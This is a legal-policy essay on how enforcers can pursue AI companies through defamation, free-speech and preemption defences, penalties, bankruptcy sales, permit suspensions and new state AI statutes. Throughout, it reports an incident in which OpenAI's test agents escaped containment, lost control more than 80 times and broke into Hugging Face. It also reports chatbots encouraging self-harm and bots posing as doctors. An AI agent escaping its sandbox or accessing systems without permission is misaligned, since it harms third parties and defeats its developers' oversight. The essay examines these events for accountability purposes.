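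In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman finds that last point absurd. He objects that words strung together are the definition of speech, and says the real puzzle is who the speaker is. He thinks that relying on users' rights let the company avoid saying whether it was the publisher, an answer that could have hurt it in a defamation case. He is also uncomfortable with defending a listener's rights when the listener was a boy who allegedly became addicted to the chatbot and used its words to harm himself. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) likewise argues that Conway got the question wrong.

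Goldman is probably right that most chatbot output will turn out to be speech in some sense. A state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would surely violate somebody's rights, and courts will want a doctrine that prohibits such a ban. But speech can still be actionable, as it is in libel and fraud cases. *The Listener's First Amendment* similarly asks how to keep a right to receive chatbot output from defeating every regulation of a product that produces words.

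Conway's ruling was provisional, and companies have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free speech group FIRE explains. Before the case settled, FIRE filed a brief calling for First Amendment protection.

Later cases have not resolved the question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation suit against Google, whose chatbot Bard had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault. She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State, who replied that it does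 not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In the same litigation OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, Law360 reported. A ruling there on the First Amendment defence would be the best guide yet to how it might work in Florida's own suit.

### Claims about words, design and actions

The First Amendment defence is strongest against a claim that a chatbot should not have given a true answer to a question. It does not protect misleading advertising, so it is unlikely to defeat deception claims about a company's own promises.

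Design claims are in between. Conway let the mother's claims proceed partly because the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Goldman considers the distinction between an app's design and its content an illusion, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app communicates. His objection is reasonable for ChatGPT's agreeableness but less persuasive for a missing parental alert.

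Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring age checks online. A month later, in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography websites to check visitors' ages. That decision concerned material that is unlawful to show to children, so it does not establish whether the government can require age checks for a homework chatbot, but the prohibition is no longer as absolute as Goldman described.

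The free speech defence is weakest when a claim concerns an AI agent's actions. Hacking laws punish unauthorised access regardless of what the intruder's commands express, so it matters little that the commands OpenAI's agents sent to Hugging Face were text. California's nuisance claim likewise concerns the access and the agents' poor containment.

A remedy can raise a free speech problem even when the claim does not. In September 2026, Florida asked the court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). OpenAI could object that this order would prevent a great deal of lawful speech to stop a small amount of harm. A narrow order about testing would be much easier to defend.

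### The executive order and what Congress has not done

To win on preemption, a company needs a federal law that conflicts with the state's case or expressly overrides it, and no such law exists for most of the claims against AI companies.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge such laws in court on the grounds that they conflict with federal law or burden interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws, and states that have them could lose some broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the resulting court fight as the test case.

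The order does not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and regulations authorised by Congress override state law, but a president's policy does not. For this reason, the privacy group EPIC has opposed each attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force's argument about interstate commerce is also hard to sustain. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states, rejecting the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects elsewhere.

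Congress, unlike the president, could displace state AI rules, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law doing so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft covered laws related to AI development. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says this may make a federal standard more likely without ending the patchwork of state rules.

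#### Why general laws are harder to displace

Nearly all the state suits against OpenAI rest on laws that apply to every business, which are harder for the federal government to preempt than a statute about AI. Courts presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over fraud, injuries and crime unless it said so clearly. A ban on deceptive advertising also burdens AI companies no more than other companies, so it is hard to argue that the ban targets a national industry.

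Exempting AI companies from every general state law would also be hard to defend to voters, because a chatbot company could then lie to them when a car dealer could not. To avoid this, the last version of the 2025 moratorium spared general consumer protection laws, but only if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

Federal law can still block claims under general state laws, however. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs overcame Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false advertisements. That same argument brought their case within a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about securities, and Judge Seeborg dismissed it in June 2026. The Supreme Court also held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device can block patients' ordinary injury claims, because a jury's verdict would impose a different safety requirement.

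If Congress set federal safety standards for AI models and barred states from adding requirements, OpenAI could argue that federal law preempts a state negligence or nuisance claim. The strength of that defence would depend heavily on the law's wording. A ban on state laws "related to AI development" might not affect a false advertising claim, but it could block an order specifying how OpenAI must test its agents.

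### How OpenAI used federal law in Florida

So far, OpenAI has used federal law in a state suit mainly to argue over which court should hear the case. Florida sued in state court, pleaded only state claims and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. On 2 July OpenAI moved the case to federal court, citing the count about data from children under 13, which relies on standards in a federal children's privacy law. Florida called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

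In September Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court. She held that a state claim does not become federal because it borrows a federal standard, and that "complete preemption" does not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Under that rare doctrine, a claim pleaded under state law counts as federal because Congress has taken over the area so thoroughly. The ruling decides which court hears the case, and OpenAI can still argue in state court that the privacy law overrides the children's data count. But a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from Google in 2022 because the state claims were consistent with the federal rules.

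The dispute delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks and left the state with the judge and jury pool it had chosen. Other companies have used the defences more aggressively. xAI, for example, sued over a state deepfake law on free speech grounds. After losing a motion in the social media litigation, Meta accused the plaintiffs of trying to "circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment" and predicted a reversal on appeal, Boies Schiller Flexner reported. If Meta wins, AI companies will cite the decision against design claims, but the Section 230 part would help them less because social media posts are written by users rather than by the company's own product. By early December, no ruling on any of the three defences had become public in the suits that states filed against OpenAI in October and November.

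The table shows how much each defence threatens the main kinds of case under the law as it stood then.

| Kind of case | Section 230 | Free speech | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal charge over a chatbot's advice | None, because federal crimes are exempt | Serious unless prosecutors prove intent | None |
| State charge over a chatbot's advice | Would block the charge, but only if the answer counts as someone else's content | Serious unless prosecutors prove intent | Low |
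| Deception claim over a company's own promises | Low | Low | Low |
| Negligence, product or nuisance claim over a chatbot's answers | Moderate, and lower for new text | High for true answers, lower for design features | Low unless Congress acts |
| Civil claim over an agent's break-in | Low | Low, except against a very broad order | Low unless Congress acts |
| Case under a state law written for AI | Depends on the law | High if the law dictates what a model may say | Highest of the six |

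## Penalties, settlements and orders that stop a product

An enforcer whose case survives those defences can ask a court for money, changes to the product, or both. So far, enforcers have obtained very little of either from the makers of large language models. By early December 2026, no civil penalty against OpenAI in any of the state suits had become public. The settlements have come from smaller companies. Pieces Technologies agreed to explain its error rates and paid nothing, and Briver paid $100,000 over two "nudify" websites. Agencies that could suspend a permit or restrict an export without first proving in court that the company had broken the law have got the fastest results.

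### What counts as one violation

Most state consumer laws set a maximum penalty for each violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500, while Florida and Texas are seeking up to $10,000. These laws rarely define a violation, so the total depends mainly on what the court counts as one.

California's suit over OpenAI's agents shows how widely the totals can vary. Except for the first and last rows, the table uses figures from the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

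| What the court counts | Number | Maximum at $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|
| The July intrusion as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| Losses of control during testing | More than 80 | Just over $200,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $1.75 million |
| Agents' edits to a site called DseWiki | About 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| Agents' actions in the Hugging Face attack | About 17,600 | $44 million |
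| People misled about OpenAI's testing (invented) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

California's courts decide case by case what counts as one violation. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court counted violations by customer, so a salesman who told one family five lies committed one violation. In a later case about misleading price comparisons by Overstock, an online retailer, a court counted violations by day.

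In 2020, a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. He based the penalty on the number of communications, mostly brochures, instruction leaflets and similar material. He found about 275,000 violations under two laws and charged $1,250 for each. An appeals court cut the total to $302 million because the state had not shown what the company's sales staff said in some of the conversations he had counted.

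OpenAI can argue that the July test was one business decision with one main victim. Attorney General Rob Bonta can reply that 700 agents did far more damage than one would have. But if the court counts each agent as a violation, the penalty depends on how many copies of the software OpenAI happened to start. If it counts each action, OpenAI would pay more for an agent that needs 50 attempts to open a file than for one that needs two.

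Counting the people OpenAI misled would fit the earlier cases better and could produce a very large total. The California Attorney General alleges that the company's assurances about secure testing misled both its customers and the public. But a judge would probably count only people who saw those assurances, and they may be a small share of OpenAI's users.

Once the court has counted the violations, it can set the penalty for each at any amount up to the maximum. California judges consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and how much the company can afford. The Constitution also bans excessive fines, but a court found that the Johnson & Johnson penalty was not excessive, partly because the company was worth about $70 billion.

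OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, $1.75 million is about 46 minutes of revenue and $44 million is about 19 hours. Neither would give OpenAI much financial reason to slow its testing. A penalty of $2.5 billion would equal about six and a half weeks of revenue.

Totals can be large when enforcers can count users. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations and ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition, under a state law specifically on biometric data that allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No state has yet shown that it can count violations on that scale for a chatbot's bad advice or an agent's escape.

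### Injunctions, refunds and deleted models

An injunction may matter more than a penalty to a company with OpenAI's revenue. It can require the company to add an age check or disconnect a test server, and the company risks further fines for contempt if it disobeys.

Courts can also order restitution, which returns what customers lost, and disgorgement, which takes the company's profits from the unlawful conduct. Restitution does little when the product is free, because a teenager who never paid for ChatGPT has no subscription fee to recover. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers, so the agency now has to rely on narrower provisions.

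#### Ordering a company to destroy a model

If a company built a model with data it had no right to use, an enforcer can ask for both the data and the model to be deleted. The FTC obtained such an order in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2022 it obtained another against WW (formerly Weight Watchers), whose weight-loss app Kurbo had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent.

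The remedy stops a company from keeping what it gained through misconduct after deleting the evidence. Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting private chats does not necessarily remove them from a model trained on them, since people can sometimes recover personal information from the model.

Deletion suited Everalbum because the misused photographs were central to what it had built. A large language model learns from text by millions of people, and the unlawful part may be a tiny fraction of it. Engineers can't reliably remove one child's conversations without retraining the model on data that excludes them. If a judge ordered the whole model destroyed over that fraction, it would cost the company perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company would have a good argument that the order was disproportionate.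 Deletion also doesn't address harms unrelated to data, such as a break-in by an AI agent.

#### Settlements with a monitor

Most consumer protection cases end in a settlement, in which the company usually admits nothing but accepts a list of duties. The stronger settlements become court or agency orders and require an outside assessor to report on compliance. Cruise's agreement with federal prosecutors, for example, required annual safety reports for three years.

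A settlement with no penalty can become expensive later. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy and paid nothing. The FTC then accused it of breaking the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of the previous year's revenue. The FTC could demand that money because the order had turned a vague duty not to deceive people into specific promises. If a state obtains a similar order against an AI company, it will only have to show that the company broke its promise, without arguing again about whether the old law covers the new harm. But such an order is worth much less if the company runs out of money or sells the product.

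### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including fictional heroes and supposed therapists. States began investigating the company after the 2024 lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Florida boy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They found possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals, weak age checks and misleading safety claims. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states and the company negotiated over fixes but "could not reach agreement".

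Only Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, had sued by then. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that his January 2026 suit relies on the state's consumer protection and data protection laws. Bloomberg Government reported that he wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Legal Reader puts the requested penalties at $2,000 or more per violation. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

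A penalty that would be minor for OpenAI could ruin a company the size of Character.AI. Character.AI had more than 2.1 million US accounts whose users gave an age under 18. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the country's population, so its share would be roughly 27,000 accounts. At $2,000 per account, the penalty would be about $55 million, close to what bidders have since offered for the platform and a licence to its technology combined.

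Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It also described AI entertainment as costly to develop, so enforcement was only part of the cause. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody bid to keep it running.

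Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally allows governments to continue enforcing consumer protection law. So Kentucky can still pursue its case and win an injunction, but to collect a penalty it would have to file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait with the other creditors.

### What happens to safety promises in a sale

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court they would expect any buyer to meet nine conditions. The conditions included age checks that do not rely only on a stated birthday, the removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers, and a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale. The attorneys general also wanted to bar a buyer from training models on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to.

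Character.AI had already removed open-ended chats for users under 18 in 2025. The states objected that this restriction could be circumvented, applied only to users the company had correctly identified as minors, and "could be rolled back at any time" by the company or a buyer. No court had ordered the restriction, and because negotiations had failed, the states had no settlement to enforce.

They had little success in getting their conditions into the sale documents. On 5 November the company filed a standard contract for buyers of the app and its other assets. It contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a material problem with the business, so a buyer could not withdraw because of one.

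The company was selling its assets "free and clear" of claims against it, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. A buyer in such a sale gets the assets without the seller's debts, which encourages higher bids and leaves more money for creditors. Kentucky's claim for past violations would therefore normally stay with the old company, while a new owner continued to operate the chatbot.

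The eventual winner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder in November, according to *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The company later identified its backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, and the buyer would have had no duty to honour deletion requests, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The data also included risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella).

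By then 42 attorneys general were objecting. They argued that the company had told users "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny found that the privacy policy did not promise to keep user data out of a transfer of the business, and the main privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law depends on such a promise. The judge nevertheless ordered that an ombudsman be appointed to examine the effect on users' privacy. The attorneys general also asked him to exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the FTC's deletion orders.

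Their pressure may have had some effect. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

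That promise depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. The states say it probably classified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, when it had no adequate age checks. The buyer would also get the AI models, which may have learned from minors' chats even if the sale excludes the chats. The buyer says it is committed to high safety and privacy standards, but users could rely on that commitment more if the court's order included it. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

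A new owner would have to obey consumer protection law, so the states could investigate anything it does after the sale, but they would be starting again with a different company. If they had obtained a court order before the bankruptcy, they could have argued that it also bound the new owner. Enforcers dealing with a financially weak company therefore have a reason to accept a modest settlement early, even if a trial might have produced a much larger penalty.

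### Suspending a permit

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department decided that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It did not have to prove either point to a judge first. Federal prosecutors took more than a year to reach their agreement with Cruise over the false report.

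The suspension also cost far more than the $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations across the country within days, which left it without fares to help pay for rebuilding its reputation. General Motors, which had invested more than $10 billion in the business, gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024. Competition and the cost of development also contributed to that decision.

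An agency can also use a permit to impose a narrower restriction. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so anyone suing would have had little harm to claim damages for. Fortune reported that the company's cars were still operating on city streets a week later.

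Even a narrow restriction can do harm. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, some passengers will take more dangerous rides while the restriction lasts. The state had to decide before it could know whether the confusion at the construction site was a rare mistake or a sign of a wider fault.

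Companies with permits still have a constitutional right to fair treatment. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a horse trainer after a drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, because the state had good grounds and a strong interest in honest racing. But the Court ruled for the trainer because the law did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. An agency can therefore act quickly in an emergency as long as the company soon gets a real chance to prove the agency wrong.

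### Using export controls to withdraw a model

Klonick recounts that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Export controls, which the Commerce Department normally administers, restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. They can also affect American customers, because a company that cannot check who is behind every account may have to shut off a model for everyone to keep it from foreign users.

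The government did not need to show that Anthropic had deceived a customer or injured anyone. Export law restricts technology based on what it could do in the wrong hands, so a company that has done nothing wrong can lose access to its market because its model is too capable.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that export controls already work as a "de facto kill switch" for advanced models and raise serious due process problems. His concern is well founded, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge an agency in court. A company can still raise constitutional objections, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The evidence may also be secret, whereas Cruise knew which crash had led to its suspension.

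State enforcers cannot use export controls. The controls would also be a poor fit for most of the harms in the state suits, such as a chatbot encouraging an American teenager to harm himself, because those harms do not involve foreign access.

### Why an enforcer cannot simply suspend ChatGPT

The United States has no general licence for language models, so no agency can suspend one the way California suspended Cruise's permits. A state that wants to stop a chatbot has to ask a judge for an injunction. In urgent cases, the judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial. In California, if a public body seeks an injunction that a statute authorises and shows that it will probably win at trial, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company, although the company can try to prove otherwise.

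This is still much slower than suspending a permit. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face in July, California sued in November, and no order in the case was public by early December. During those months OpenAI alone decided which tests to continue, and the public had to rely on the company's own new safeguards to prevent another escape.

A licensing agency could have acted within days, but it could also have made a very harmful mistake. Suspending Cruise took a few hundred cars off the road, whereas suspending ChatGPT would cut off hundreds of millions of people and raise free speech objections that don't arise with driverless cars. An agency under political control could also threaten a company with suspension because its chatbot had annoyed the government. The case for acting first and holding a hearing later is therefore much stronger for a particular dangerous test than for a whole service.

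Withdrawing a product from the public would not have prevented the July intrusion, which began in an internal test. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to this kind of internal use. A restriction like the one on Waymo would be more useful, because it could cover OpenAI's hacking tests and leave ChatGPT available. But a legislature would first have to give some agency the power to impose it.

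## New offences and duties written to fill the gap

Legislatures have been more willing to change what an enforcer must prove against an AI company than to set up an agency that could halt the company's tests. One California law removes a defence, and other laws in California and New York create duties that a company can breach unintentionally. A proposal published in August 2026 would make it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

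### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law's effect is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence, and the only attempt it described was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claim, including any mental state it requires. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by letting defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of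 the blame.

In a civil suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI therefore could not argue that it was not responsible because the agents picked the target themselves. It could still argue, using much of the same evidence, that no reasonable company would have expected the agents to get out. In a suit over a shooting, it could still blame the gunman.

AB 316 is also of limited use to public enforcers. The office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, says it applies to "civil defendants", so prosecutors cannot use it in a criminal case. It also covers only harm "to the plaintiff". When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sues for the people of the state, OpenAI may object that Hugging Face was the injured party.

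### Duties that a company can break by accident

A law that requires a company to publish a plan or report an incident is easier to enforce, because the enforcer only has to show that the company failed to do so. The table compares three such laws with the Texas AI act, which takes a different approach.

| Law | Who can sue | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on advanced models | The attorney general | None, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
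| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Anyone whom a violation injures | None for most duties, but some apply only if the company knows the user is a minor | Damages of $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if greater |
| New York RAISE Act, on advanced models | The attorney general | None for a missing report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Texas AI act | The attorney general | Intent | $200,000 for a violation the company cannot fix |

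#### SB 53 and the incident it missed

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only if the company also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek a penalty if one of these large developers does any of the following:

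- fails to publish or submit a required document, such as its safety framework
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about its risks or how it manages them
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own framework

The last of these is the most original, because a company that breaks the safety rules it wrote for itself commits a violation even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general does not have to prove what any employee knew or that the breach caused an accident.

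*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. That limit reflects a late compromise. Amendments recorded in a California Assembly analysis of the final bill narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's sponsors had already given up much of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to Pho.

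An intrusion that injures nobody can still be the best available warning of one that will, so requiring reports only when someone is physically injured defeats much of their purpose. OpenAI now seems to accept this. It had opposed SB 53, but a month after the intrusion became public, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

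SB 53 may still apply to other conduct. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. If a company told the office that its tests were securely isolated when its staff had good reason to doubt that, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the statement alone.

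SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under California's general law on unfair competition. If a company failed to report 80 incidents that SB 53 covered, the maximum would be $80 million rather than $200,000. For a single violation, though, the maximum is only about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The first public dispute over the law concerned the meaning of a company's own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a court accepted that explanation, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks.

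No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September while monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His November complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies", but SB 53 penalises only a failure to follow the published framework, and the complaint's title page cites the older laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

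#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. Like California's SB 53, it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), they must also register with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 generally allows 15 days to report an incident.

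An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will handle registration and incident reports under the RAISE Act. Most states lack an office that regularly receives information from developers and does not have to begin with a subpoena. On 17 November, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027.

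#### SB 243 and companion chatbots

SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that people use for companionship. A company that runs one must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could reasonably think otherwise. The company must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.

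The statute requires a suicide-prevention procedure, so a parent who sues over a missing one does not have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product or whether releasing it was negligent. The parent still has to show that the violation caused an injury. The duties to minors are weaker because they depend on what the company knows about its users' ages, so a company with poor age checks owes them to fewer users.

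California's SB 243 lets injured people sue but does not name a public enforcer. A city attorney or district attorney can probably still enforce it by suing over a violation as an "unlawful" business practice under the state's unfair competition law. The largest state suits over chatbots and teenagers in 2026 came from Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states, none of which can enforce SB 243.

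### Texas puts intent back

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect the same day as SB 53. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

Because the act requires intent, it leaves most of the gap open for autonomous output. If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts because its training made it too agreeable, nobody intended that result. The act would cover someone who deliberately built a chatbot to coach people into suicide, but that person might already be committing a crime. When Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued OpenAI in October over much the same harms, neither of his two reported counts relied on the new act.

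A reasonable argument for Texas's intent requirement is that the First Amendment often requires proof of intent before a state can punish someone for words that encourage a crime, so a ban without it might not survive in court. But the argument does not apply to a missing age check or a badly isolated test, where a legislature can impose a duty without regulating a model's output. Texas could have kept the intent requirement for speech and added separate duties of care.

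### The proposed crime of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who used to advise on policy in Australia, has proposed an offence that would not depend on anyone's intent. As Slabe describes it, the prosecutor would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system does not need to have known or intended anything.
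2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deploying it.

The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and used due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe calls this "a negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed".

#### The British and American models

Britain first used this structure in a 2010 bribery law and later extended it to tax evasion and fraud. Under the fraud offence, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or someone else acting for it commits fraud to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, and it bears this burden because it has the evidence.

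The British offence still requires a person to commit a crime. Slabe would require harm instead, because an AI system cannot commit a crime. This solves the problem that an AI system has no guilty mind, but it makes the offence much broader, since businesses cause plenty of harm lawfully. For example, a trading agent that outperforms its rivals may cost them millions. A workable statute would have to list the kinds of harm it covers, such as death, serious injury and unauthorised access to computers.

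The American precedents support Slabe less than the British ones do. In *Park*, prosecutors had to disprove the grocery executive's claim that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Slabe also cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to offences that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. That crime requires a wilful failure, but Slabe's offence would not.

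Reversing the burden of proof could also lead to a constitutional challenge. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, but the state still had to prove every element of murder. An AI company could argue that carelessness is what makes Slabe's offence a crime, so the prosecutor should have to prove it. Congress could avoid the problem by making negligence an element, but prosecutors would then have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

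#### How the Hugging Face facts would fit

The facts of the July intrusion are a good test of the proposal, although no new offence could apply to the intrusion because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

The prosecutor could easily prove the first element if the damage threshold was low, but Slabe does not suggest a figure. Hugging Face's costs would probably exceed the $5,000 minimum for most private suits under the federal hacking law, but they would be far below $1 billion, the amount of damage SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. The second element would be easy to prove because OpenAI had built the models and was running them in its own test.

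The trial would therefore focus on OpenAI's precautions. The company could point to its attempt at isolation and to industry practice, while prosecutors could point to the earlier warning signs. Prosecutors would not have to show whether OpenAI had ignored or missed them. OpenAI would have to prove that its monitoring was reasonable, which would be difficult because it noticed the intrusion only after the intrusion had ended.

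Anthropic's incidents show how much the burden of proof matters. If the harm were serious enough, Slabe's offence would require the company to prove that it had made reasonable checks, and it would not help that nobody knew about the internet connection.

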